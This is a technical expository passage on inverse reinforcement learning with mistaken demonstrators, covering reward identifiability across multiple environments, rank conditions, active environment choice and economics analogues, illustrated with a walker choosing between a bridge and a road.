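Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on simulated demonstrators with false beliefs. In three small gridworlds, the agent could reach a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and it had to avoid getting stuck in lava. It moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but the demonstrators believed this happened less often, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much closer and safer. The learner knew everything about the reward except how much the goal was worth.

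As the demonstrators' beliefs got worse, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly, but less than proportionally to the policy divergence. It grew fastest in the gridworld where false beliefs changed the policy most. To judge how much error a false belief will cause, a learner should therefore look at how much it changes the demonstrator's choices.

The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Simulated pilots misjudged how much the craft would accelerate for each unit of engine power, so they used too little power and landed short of the pad. Again, the error was small when the divergence was small.

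Finally, they collected flights from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. These people tended not to account properly for gravity, and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then blended a near-optimal policy with the imitation policy and used the blend as the learner's model. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation policy's share of the blend grew.

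These results are encouraging for false beliefs of ordinary size, but in every experiment the learner inferred a single number. It could not have attributed a crash to a pilot who enjoyed falling, because no value of that number represents such a preference. The human experiment also improved the learner's model by mixing in the policy of the people it was learning from, but that doesn't show how to find their false beliefs.

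### Tolerating suboptimal demonstrators

Another approach drops the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) defines her *shortfall* under a reward as the value of the best policy minus the value of hers, both computed with the true dynamics. The learner sets a tolerance ε and keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's shortfall is at most ε. These rewards form a *feasible set*. With several demonstrators, each with her own tolerance, the learner keeps only the rewards in all of their feasible sets.

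The method needs no theory of why she falls short, so it covers false beliefs along with carelessness and lack of skill. But the true reward stays in the set only if her shortfall under it is at most ε. Kim and colleagues assume the declared tolerances are large enough for this.

Suppose the way to the bridge is longer, so that taking it lowers the walker's reward by 0.5, and being early is worth 1.5. She is sure that the bridge is open, so she expects it to be worth 1 more than the road and takes it on 73.1% of evenings. It is actually open on 10% of them, so taking it is worth −0.5 + 0.15 = −0.35 on average. She would do best to always take the road, and her shortfall is 0.731 × 0.35, or about 0.26 an evening. Her false belief causes only part of this shortfall, since a well-informed walker with the same wishes and the same noise would still take the bridge on 41% of evenings and fall short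 by 0.14.

The table shows which values of the bridge's actual worth each tolerance allows, given her behaviour. (Kim and colleagues also require the reward's values to be nonnegative and add up to 1. We keep the walker's own scale.)

| Tolerance ε | Lowest worth allowed | Highest worth allowed | Contains the true −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.37 | no |
| 0.26 | −0.36 | 0.97 | yes |
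| 0.5 | −0.68 | 1.86 | yes |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner excludes the true reward. This error does not show up as an empty feasible set, because a constant reward makes every policy equally good and so belongs to every feasible set. With a tolerance of 0.26, the set includes the true reward, but also rewards under which she should take the bridge every evening. Each row limits only the total c + 0.1u, so even a narrow range would not determine whether she wants to be early or likes the bridge.

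More demonstrators can narrow the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator makes it strictly smaller if she spends enough time, relative to her tolerance, on state-action pairs that nobody has tried before. For example, if the earlier records cover 20 pairs and she spends 40% of her (discounted) time on others, any tolerance below 0.4/20 = 0.02 is small enough. They also show that the set can come close to the set of rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. One of their conditions is that the declared tolerances are close to the actual shortfalls under suitable rewards.

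That condition is hard to meet when the demonstrator is mistaken. To declare the right tolerance, the learner has to know how much reward the demonstrator loses through her mistake, which depends on what she wants and what she believes. Adding people who share her mistake doesn't help much. If everyone in town thinks the bridge is always open, they all make the same bad choice, and a tolerance that is too low for one of them may exclude the true reward for all of them.

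Tolerance works best when mistakes are frequent but do little harm, as in the bingo-cage experiments. A small tolerance would allow for the average subject's mistakes there, and the learner wouldn't need to find out what subjects believed.

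## Recovering the reward from several environments the demonstrator understands

A longer record from one environment can't separate the walker's wish to be early from a liking for the bridge, but a record from a second environment can. Suppose the bridge is open on half of all evenings, she knows this, and she takes it 73.1% of the time. Then the town repairs the bridge and tells everyone that it will always be open, and she starts taking it on 88.1% of evenings. Her log-odds have risen from 1 to 2. With c for the worth of the bridge itself and u for the worth of being early, the learner has two equations:

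c + 0.5u = 1

c + u = 2

So u = 2 and c = 0. She wants to be early and has no feelings about the bridge.

This works only if she wants the same things before and after the repair, and if she knows how often the bridge is open in each case. If she is wrong about how often it is open, the learner multiplies u by the wrong numbers. Most research on learning from several environments makes both assumptions.

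### An experimenter who chooses the environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an experimenter could learn by putting the same agent into one environment after another. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state.

They distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Ambiguity is *experimental* when two rewards both fit the agent's behaviour in the environments tried so far but would lead to different behaviour in another environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y along the way. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is worth something to it, and the experimenter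 learns roughly how y compares with x.

No experiment can remove *representational* ambiguity, which includes multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding the same constant to each. Amin and Singh regard both as a choice of units, so they rescale every reward function to run from 0 to 1. A constant reward function also fits any record of behavior, so they require the right answer only when the true reward function isn't constant.

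If the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, she can remove the experimental ambiguity to any desired precision. She first finds the best and worst states. To find the best, she pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions in each state, one to stay there and one to move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst state the same way.

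The experimenter then places the other states between the best and worst states. In each of them, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. She finds the α at which the agent switches between staying and gambling by halving the remaining range with each experiment, and she can do this for all the states at once. With 1,000 states, she needs about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision.

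The same gamble would work on a perfectly optimal walker. Suppose a bus always gets her home at seven, between "early" and "late", and the experimenter varies the chance that the bridge is open. If she switches from the bus to the bridge when that chance passes 70%, getting home at seven is worth 0.7 on a scale where late is 0 and early is 1. This inference requires her to believe the chance that the experimenter announces.

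Few experimenters can set the dynamics freely. For those who have to choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of possible rewards, whatever the agent does. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume after n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after at most n·ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper bound on the initial volume.

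The idea was tested on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the learner saw only one maze, its largest error in estimating any square's reward was above 5, even with the best maze and settings found.

### Subtracting one policy from another

A learner needs far fewer environments to recover the reward from a soft-optimal demonstrator than from a perfectly optimal one, because soft-optimal behavior shows how much better the best action is in each state, not just which action is best. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough when the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

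Let p₁ and p₂ be the dynamics of the two environments, π₁ and π₂ her policies in them, and V₁ and V₂ her soft values. Her discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ may differ too. The formula for every reward that fits a policy applies in each environment:

r(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')]

r(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

E₁ and E₂ are averages under p₁ and p₂. The reward is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

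log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s) = V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] − V₂(s) + γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

The learner can observe everything on the left-hand side. On the right-hand side, it knows the transition probabilities and discount factors, so only the soft values are unknown, and the equations are linear in them. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|·|A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Once the learner has solved for V₁, it can compute the reward from the first formula.

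The solution is never unique, because adding k to every reward raises V₁ by k/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by k/(1 − γ₂) in every state without changing her choices. At most 2|S| − 1 of the equations can therefore be independent. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients, which stacks the equations for all the actions, has rank 2|S| − 1.

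A lower rank prevents us from recovering the reward up to a constant, because V₁ and V₂ can then change in another way that still satisfies the equations. If V₁ changes by x, the reward changes by x(s) − γ₁E₁[x(s')]. This change is the same for every state and action only if x is constant, so any other x gives a reward that fits both policies but differs from the original by more than a constant.

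Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition: two functions of the state, one for each environment, can produce the same potential shaping only if at least one of them is constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is hard to verify, whereas a computer can calculate the rank of a matrix directly. They calculated the rank for 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and it was the required 35 every time.

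### An open bridge and a closed one

A case with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the walker is either at home or in town, which are on opposite sides of the river. Each evening she either stays where she is or sets out for the other side. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The bridge is always open in environment 1 and always closed in environment 2, where setting out brings her back to where she started. She knows which environment she is in.

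When the bridge is open, she stays at home with probability 73.1% and leaves town for home with probability 73.1%. When it is closed, she chooses each action half the time on both sides. The four equations are:

| State and action | log π₂ − log π₁ | Equals |
|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | −0.38 | 0.5V₁(home) − 0.5V₂(home) |
| Town, stay | 0.62 | 0.5V₁(town) − 0.5V₂(town) |
| Home, set out | 0.62 | V₁(home) − 0.5V₁(town) − 0.5V₂(home) |
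| Town, set out | −0.38 | V₁(town) − 0.5V₁(home) − 0.5V₂(town) |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives 1 = 0.5V₁(home) − 0.5V₁(town), so the soft value of being at home is 2 higher than that of being in town. Subtracting the second from the fourth gives the same equation with the signs reversed. Three of the four equations are therefore independent, which meets the condition because 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

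Putting the values back into the formula for r, the learner finds that an evening starting at home is worth 2 more than one starting in town, whether she stays or sets out, so setting out has no worth in itself. Her change of habits also rules out the log-policy reward, which fits her behaviour only when the bridge is open.

The repeated equation also provides a check. If its two versions had been inconsistent, no single reward could have explained her behaviour in both environments under the assumed beliefs.

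Changing the discount factor can have the same effect as changing the bridge. Suppose the learner watches two people with the same reward in the same environment, one more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues show that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the actions vary enough in where they lead. Precisely, if we subtract each action's transition matrix from that of one reference action and stack the differences, the resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1. The open bridge meets this condition. In practice, it is difficult to find two people who differ only in patience and to know how patient each of them is.

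### Two climates that teach the learner too little

Now let the two states be dry and wet evenings, and let the actions be taking the bridge and taking the road. In environment 1, each evening's weather is an independent coin toss. In environment 2, the weather matches the previous evening's nine times out of ten. The dynamics differ, but her route doesn't affect the weather in either environment.

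On a dry evening, both routes therefore have the same expected future, and the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The same is true on a wet evening. Only two of the four equations are independent, so the condition fails. The learner can work out how much she prefers the bridge to the road in each kind of weather, but it can't tell whether she prefers dry evenings to wet ones, because she never chooses between them.

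More climates would not help. Rolland and colleagues call a part of the state *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its current one, not on the person's actions. They prove that if the state has an exogenous part, no number of environments is enough to identify the full reward, even if that part behaves differently in each environment and affects everything else. Such variables are common in economics, where a firm can't control the stock market and a shop can't control its customers' demand.

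### Rewards that transfer without being identified

The learner often doesn't need to know how she feels about the weather. It can predict her route in a third climate using any reward that fits her behavior in the first two, because all such rewards give the same answer. It would need to know more to predict whether she would move to a drier town.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether every reward that fits the first two environments produces the right policy in a third. The third environment adds |S| unknown soft values, V₃, along with its own equations. Every such reward produces the right policy there if and only if the new equations raise the rank by exactly |S|. In that case, the new equations only determine V₃, so watching the demonstrator in the third environment would teach the learner nothing new about the reward.

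They applied the test to a grid of 100 squares where wind from a random direction pushes the agent one extra step. Because the wind is exogenous, the full reward cannot be recovered. Each demonstrator in a new wind pattern narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four demonstrators, and adding more did not narrow it further. The learner's reward then differed from the true one but gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern the learner had never seen. They conjecture that the number of demonstrators needed is linked to the number of wind directions.

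The other example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, the learner needs a rank of 799 to recover the reward, but two environments with different amounts of randomness in productivity give a rank of only 552. The reward the learner infers still predicts the firm's behaviour in a third environment where that randomness is at least 15 times as large.

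The learner can sometimes recover the rest of the reward if it knows that the reward depends on only a few features. If it knows that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, it has only three weights to find, and the enlarged system of equations has the full rank of 803. This determines even the constant, because no combination of the three features is the same in every state.

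### How different the environments must be

Meeting the rank condition is enough only if the learner has unlimited data. Suppose, in the walker's two equations, that the repair raises the bridge's chance of being open from 50% to just 51%. The learner estimates u as the change in the walker's log-odds divided by the change in that chance. With 1,000 evenings before the repair and 1,000 after, the standard error of the estimate is about 10, when the true u is 2. If the repair instead raises the chance to 100%, the standard error is about 0.24.

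The rank is also hard to measure reliably, since a tiny error in an estimated probability can make a matrix that fails the rank condition appear to meet it. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the condition is guaranteed to hold when this value exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With four actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε.

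*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses angles to measure how much two environments differ. For each environment, the changes to the reward that don't change the policy form a subspace, which is like a line or plane through the origin but can have more dimensions. The two subspaces are compared by their *principal angles*. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle when each new direction must be at right angles to the one already chosen from the same subspace, and so on.

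Constant rewards belong to both subspaces, so the first angle is always zero. If the second is also zero, the subspaces share another direction, and the learner can't identify the reward. In the two-state example, I get a second angle of about 27 degrees between the closed bridge and the open one. The second angle is only 0.23 degrees between a bridge open 50% of the time and one open 51% of the time.

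Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the larger the second principal angle between two environments, the better a reward learned from both of them transfers to a new one. They also prove that a reward learned from only one environment transfers reliably to another if the *largest* principal angle between the two is small. A learner can thus rely on its old records to predict the walker after a 1% improvement in the bridge, but it should also watch her when the bridge is closed if it has to predict her in any environment.

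### Choosing the next environment

Changing the environment can be easier than collecting more demonstrations. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter the weight of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose each environment from a finite list and then watch one or more demonstrations there. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known noise scale. The aim is to minimize the learner's worst loss across the list. The loss in an environment is how much the demonstrator would lose, measured by her own reward, if she followed the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward.

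Their method measures how much each possible change in the reward would alter the policy in each environment. A demonstration is informative about changes that would alter the policy a lot, but not about changes that wouldn't affect it. This information adds up over rounds. The *information gain* of an environment is large when it is informative about changes that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

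For example, suppose the learner has watched the walker for many evenings with the bridge open half the time, and c = 0 and u = 2. It can estimate c + 0.5u almost exactly, but it can't separate u from c, because any increase in u could be offset by a decrease in c half as large. Another evening at 50% would not help with this. By my calculation, an evening with the bridge always closed is about 3,200 times as informative for separating them as one with the bridge open 51% of the time. It is also 2.4 times as informative as an evening with the bridge always open, because her choice is less predictable when the bridge is closed.

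The algorithm has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner goes through the list in turn and forms a first estimate of the reward. It needs one because the information in each environment depends on what the demonstrator wants.
2. After that, it calculates every environment's information gain from its current estimate, picks the environment with the largest, watches new demonstrations there and updates the estimate.

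Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss in any environment is at most its information gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for all of them. The second phase therefore sends the learner to the environment where its reward might transfer worst. After n rounds, the loss in every environment on the list is at most of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, so twice as many rounds roughly halve the bound. (This requires that the warm-up take no more than half the rounds and that each round not include too many demonstrations.)

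The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. A learner that keeps cycling through the list wastes most of its demonstrations if only one environment on it is informative. In environments not on the list, the learner faces a further error that more demonstrations can't reduce, because some aspects of the reward affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments. A preference for dry evenings would be one such aspect if the learner had only watched her in different climates.

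*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) describes the closest earlier method, which selects environments where the current reward estimate should perform worst. According to Villin and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, this method produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but came without a guarantee. It is also slow, because choosing the environment for round 50 from a list of 100 requires solving on the order of 5,000 planning problems. The newer method instead reuses policies it already computed when estimating the reward.

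Villin and colleagues compared the methods on lists of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In one kind of list, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the other, some environments were much more distinctive than the rest. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each learned reward in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss across those environments, multiplied by 100.

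| How the learner chose environments | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the list of evenly different environments, watching the demonstrator in several of them mattered much more than choosing them carefully, and taking each in turn did slightly better than environment design. On the uneven list, environment design cut the loss by about a third compared with taking turns. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well.

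The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 small mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The version with a warm-up, which is the one the theorem covers, caught up only after about 60. The best results therefore came from a version without a guarantee. Villin and colleagues think their warm-up is longer than necessary.

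The active learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. She then wandered at random, which showed that she valued equally all the squares she could reach. The walker's indifference when the bridge is closed likewise rules out a liking for the walk itself.

These simulated demonstrators were exactly soft-optimal for the true reward and planned with the true dynamics of every maze, including those with no way through. A person might search those mazes for an exit, not knowing there is none.

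An appendix allows for one kind of error, in which the demonstrator acts on a slightly wrong reward that is the same in every environment. This covers someone who has slightly misunderstood the aim of the task, and someone whose choices are noisier or steadier than the learner assumes, since that only rescales the reward. The learner's loss then grows in proportion to the reward the demonstrator loses through her error, and no number of demonstrations removes this extra loss. A false belief about the dynamics usually isn't covered, because the reward that would explain the resulting behavior changes from one environment to the next.

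## Several environments when the demonstrator is mistaken about them

When the town repaired the bridge and the walker's log-odds rose from 1 to 2, the learner found her reward by putting in the true chances that the bridge was open, 50% and 100%. But her choices depend on the chances she believes, q₁ before the repair and q₂ after it:

c + q₁u = 1

c + q₂u = 2

That makes two equations in four unknowns. A third environment would add an equation, but it would also add q₃.

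The same thing happens to the general equations when we replace the true dynamics with the believed dynamics b₁ and b₂:

log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s) = V₁(s) − γ₁E_b₁[V₁(s')] − V₂(s) + γ₂E_b₂[V₂(s')]

With known dynamics, these equations were linear in the soft values, so the learner could solve them. Now they contain products of unknown beliefs and unknown soft values, so they are no longer linear. The rank condition also has to hold for b₁ and b₂ instead of the true dynamics, and the demonstrator can believe that two very different environments are similar.

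### More environments bring more unknown beliefs

Herman and colleagues treat the demonstrator's reward, her beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. The learner can measure the real dynamics, but not her beliefs. Her policy in each new environment provides |S|(|A| − 1) observed numbers, but her beliefs about its dynamics add |S||A|(|S| − 1) unknowns. The second number is larger whenever there are at least two states, so each environment widens the gap between unknowns and observations. With ten states and two actions, for example, each environment adds 10 observations and 180 unknowns.

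To prove that the ambiguity is real, we need different rewards that fit every environment. For the repaired bridge, they are easy to find:

| Worth of the bridge itself c | Worth of being early u | Belief before the repair | Belief after it | The walker it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% | 100% | wants to be early and knows the facts |
| 0 | 4 | 25% | 50% | wants it twice as much and halves every chance |
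| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 75% | also likes the bridge a little |
| 3 | −2 | 100% | 50% | loves the bridge, would rather be late, and thinks the repair made it less reliable |

The first two women would behave the same way at any bridge the town could build, because halving every chance and doubling u leaves the product of chance and u unchanged.

A similar construction works in larger environments. Add a small amount d to the reward for one action in one state. Then, in each environment, shift some of her belief about that action from a better next state to a worse one, until γE_b[V(s')] has fallen by d. Her long-run value for the action is the same as before, so her soft values and her policy are too. This is possible wherever she thinks the action might lead to something better than the worst state. For any finite number of such environments, some d is small enough to work in all of them. (Stuart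 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have claimed more broadly that more environments do not help.)

### A walker who does not notice the change

Suppose the walker lives near a bridge that is open on 10% of evenings, and then moves to a town where the bridge is open on 40%. She takes each bridge on 73.1% of evenings. A learner that assumes correct beliefs has to solve

c + 0.1u = 1

c + 0.4u = 1

The only solution is u = 0 and c = 1, so the learner infers that she does not care about arriving early and likes bridges.

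In fact, being early is worth u = 2 to her, and she has no preference about bridges. She assumes that any bridge is open half the time and hasn't noticed that these two differ, so her log-odds are 0.5 × 2 = 1 in both towns.

The second town made the learner's answer worse. From the first town alone, the learner could have inferred c = 0 and u = 10, which exaggerates her wish to be early but still includes it. An assistant that uses u = 0 will never call her a taxi, even on an evening when the bridge is closed and a taxi costing 0.5 would leave her 1.5 better off.

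The same result holds with more than two bridges. If her beliefs and discount factor are the same in every environment, so is her policy. The log-policy reward fits a policy under any dynamics, so it fits her behaviour in all of the environments. If the environments also satisfy the rank condition, it is the only reward that fits, up to an additive constant. Choosing environments that meet this condition therefore only makes the learner more certain that she values her actions for their own sake.

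A belief that stays the same when the environment changes therefore affects choices in the way a preference does. It adds q·u to the appeal of every bridge, just as a liking for bridges would add c.

Most people notice some changes. In the walker's case, the learner infers

û = u × (q₂ − q₁)/(p₂ − p₁)

which is the true worth of being early multiplied by the change in her belief as a share of the change in the facts. If the repair raises the bridge's chance of being open from 50% to 100% but she thinks it has risen only to 75%, the learner infers û = 1 instead of 2, and attributes the rest to a liking for the bridge of 0.5. If her belief moves the wrong way, û has the wrong sign. For example, the town might improve the bridge from 50% to 60%, but leave scaffolding up that makes her think it is open only 40% of the time. The learner then infers û = −2 and concludes that she would rather be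 late.

Economists face a version of this problem when they measure how patient people are. One way to do this, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, is to find something that affects what people can expect later but not what they get now. If people don't respond to it, that is evidence that they are myopic. De Groote and Verboven used this idea to study Belgian households' adoption of solar panels, which the government subsidised mainly by paying for future electricity production rather than the initial investment. But patient households would respond as weakly as impatient ones if they doubted that the government would keep paying. The inference is safer when people do respond. Chevalier and Goolsbee used textbooks' resale prices to test whether students look ahead. They found strong evidence that students do, which would be hard to explain if students had never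 thought about resale.

Learning from several environments requires the dynamics to change, and people's beliefs are least reliable just after a change. *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) cites Manski's argument that one generation can't learn correct expectations from an earlier one if an economy-wide shock changes the dynamics in between. The same is true if the younger generation can't fully observe what happened to the older one.

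Some changes are also hard to notice. If a laboratory changes the friction of an object without telling a robot's operator, she will at first move the robot as before. Villin and colleagues' method does not account for this when choosing environments. Cao and colleagues motivate the search for rewards with Robert Lucas's critique of economic forecasting, in which he argued that people's optimal decision rules change when their circumstances do. However, people can adapt only to changes they know about.

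### Using the extra observations as a test

Observing the demonstrator in several environments can still reveal a false assumption. If her beliefs are correct, each new environment adds observations but no unknowns. With n environments, the learner has n|S|(|A| − 1) observed numbers to explain with |S||A| − 1 reward values, excluding the additive constant. With ten states and two actions, two environments give 20 observations for 19 values, and three give 30. The learner can use the extra observations to test the joint assumption that her beliefs are correct and her reward is the same in every environment. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the case where no reward explains the policies in two environments, and in that case the joint assumption is false.

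The earlier example with two states, home and town, has four observed numbers and three reward values, so one observation is surplus. The walker knows when the bridge is open. Suppose that when it is closed, she can see this from her window at home, but in town she can't and wrongly gives it an even chance of being open. At home she then stays half the time, as before, but in town she sets out on 68.4% of evenings instead of 50%. From her choices at home, the learner infers that when the bridge is open, the soft value of being at home is 2 higher than that of being in town, but from her choices in town it infers a difference of only 0.46. No single reward gives both differences, so the test fails.

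This failure doesn't show that her belief is at fault. Perhaps she enjoys an evening walk in town during the season when the bridge is closed. The learner can always keep the assumption of correct beliefs by letting her reward change between environments, because the formula for the misread reward gives a reward that fits her choices in each environment under its true dynamics. Or it can keep the reward stable and let her beliefs be wrong, as long as the differences in reward are large enough for beliefs to explain her choices. A wrong noise scale or discount factor could also make the test fail.

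Passing the test doesn't show that her beliefs are correct either. A walker who treats all bridges alike will pass at any number of bridges. So will one whose belief is a straight-line function of the truth, q = α + κp, such as the woman who halves every chance, because her log-odds are then (c + αu) + κu·p. A learner that assumes correct beliefs will fit these walkers' choices perfectly but infer the wrong taste for bridges and the wrong worth of being early.

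The test can detect beliefs that are right about some bridges and wrong about others. Suppose three bridges are open on 10%, 50% and 90% of evenings, and u = 2. She is right about the first two but thinks the third is also open on 50% of evenings. Her log-odds are then 0.2, 1 and 1, but with correct beliefs the third would be 1.8. With 1,000 evenings at each bridge, this gap of 0.8 is 4.7 standard errors, so the learner would almost certainly detect it. With 100 evenings at each, the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

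These choices also contain some information about her beliefs, even if the learner knows neither c nor u. If both are the same at every bridge, then

(L₃ − L₁)/(L₂ − L₁) = (q₃ − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁)

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are her log-odds. The left-hand side is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so in her mind the third bridge is no more reliable than the second. The true chances give a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, use similar reasoning to test firms' beliefs about their competitors. In their study of retail chains, they assume that the rival's store network from the previous year has no direct effect on a firm's profit this year and matters only because it affects what the firm expects the rival to do. The network therefore has the same role as the bridge's reliability. Under this assumption, correct beliefs restrict how the firm's choices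 should vary with the rival's network. They test these restrictions by comparing how well the model fits the data with and without them.

The finding that Burger King's beliefs were biased depends on the assumption that a rival's old stores don't directly affect a firm's profit. If they do, for example because they have already won over local customers, the test might find bias in a firm whose beliefs are correct.

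### When her beliefs follow a known rule

The learner can recover the reward if it knows how the demonstrator distorts the facts. Suppose she believes every chance is halfway between its true value and 50%, so that q = 0.25 + 0.5p. When the repair raises the bridge's chance from 50% to 100%, her belief rises from 50% to 75%. With u = 2, her log-odds rise from 1 to 1.5. A learner that knows this rule solves c + 0.5u = 1 and c + 0.75u = 1.5, and correctly finds c = 0 and u = 2. In larger environments, it can apply the rule to the true dynamics, use the result in place of p and check the rank condition as before.

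Even if the learner knows that she applies the same rule everywhere, it can't separate the size of the distortion from the strength of her wish to be early unless it also knows how far she shifts each probability. Some rules leave too little variation even when the learner knows them. If it knows that she puts every bridge at 50%, it avoids the false conclusion that u = 0, but each new bridge only gives the same equation, c + 0.5u = 1.

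Correcting for a mistaken belief can also do harm if the demonstrator no longer holds it. Suppose the walker uses the repaired bridge for a month and learns that it is always open. Her log-odds rise to 2. A learner that still puts her belief at 75% now solves c + 0.5u = 1 and c + 0.75u = 2, which gives u = 4 and c = −1. It wrongly infers that she dislikes the bridge and wants to be early twice as much as she does. A learner that assumed correct beliefs would have inferred both values correctly.

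Reddy and colleagues estimate the distortion instead of assuming it. They watch people do training tasks with known rewards, infer the dynamics these people have in mind, and use those dynamics to infer rewards in new tasks. This depends on people bringing the same beliefs to the new tasks. If they learn from the training tasks, the method will correct for mistakes they no longer make.

### When her beliefs stay the same as a deadline approaches

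An and colleagues avoid adding new beliefs by following people through the same environment as a deadline approaches. Each period acts a little like a new environment because people have less future to plan for, which changes their choices. Because An and colleagues assume that preferences and beliefs about the dynamics stay the same, more periods add observations without adding unknowns.

In the last period, people's choices depend only on immediate reward, so the learner can infer their preferences between actions even if their beliefs are wrong. If it sets the reward of one action in each state to zero, it can also calculate the value of each state in that period. It can then use choices in the second-to-last period to infer how likely people think each action is to lead to the better states.

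Even then, the choices reveal only comparisons between beliefs. An and colleagues therefore need one trusted belief as an anchor: what people expect to happen after one action in one state. As evidence that such anchors exist, they cite a survey in which people's beliefs about their own survival matched actuarial statistics at age 68.

If the data leave out the last period, the method needs at least 2J periods, where J is the number of states. With ten states, that is 20 periods, or 18 if the data include the last one. If the learner already knows all of people's beliefs about one action, 11 periods are enough, or 9 with the last one. When there is no last period, choices don't vary over time in this way, so the method needs an extra state variable that affects the reward linearly and whose dynamics the learner knows. The survey of dynamic games adds that people must be right about that variable.

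An and colleagues applied their approach to married women's decisions about paid work, using a long-running American household survey. They found that low-income households were too optimistic about their income rising, while high-income households were too pessimistic about it falling. In their simulations, correct beliefs would make women in low- and middle-income households more likely to work and those in high-income households less likely.

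The most likely reason for this approach to fail is that demonstrators learn about their environment while being observed, which An and colleagues explicitly assume does not happen. Someone who gradually discovers how her work affects the household's income will change her choices for that reason, but the method will attribute the change to the approaching deadline. The data requirement makes this worse, because 20 periods give people plenty of time to learn.

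### Environments where her beliefs can be trusted

Some environments are so simple that the demonstrator is probably right about them. The learner can infer the demonstrator's reward there and then use it to infer her beliefs in other environments.

Suppose a sign at the fork shows the walker whether the bridge is open tonight. If it reads "closed", she takes the bridge half the time, so c = 0. If it reads "open", she takes it 88.1% of the time, so c + u = 2 and u = 2. The bridges that are open on 10% and 40% of evenings have no sign, and her log-odds of taking each are 1. The learner can now calculate that she believes each is open with probability q = (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. It infers that she wants to be early and is too optimistic about both bridges, and an assistant could tell her so.

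In a larger environment, the demonstrator's choices in trusted environments that satisfy the rank condition determine the whole reward up to a constant. As with any known reward, though, her choices in other environments reveal only part of what she believes.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan use anchors of this kind. They assume that a chain has correct beliefs about markets close to its rival's stores, but let it have any beliefs about unexplored markets further away. They prove that, under their assumption about profits, reliable estimates of a firm's beliefs at two values of the rival's network are enough to identify all its beliefs and the parts of its profits that matter. Two are enough in the example of the three bridges for the same reason. If the learner trusts her beliefs about the first two bridges, it can work out c and u, and then her belief about the third.

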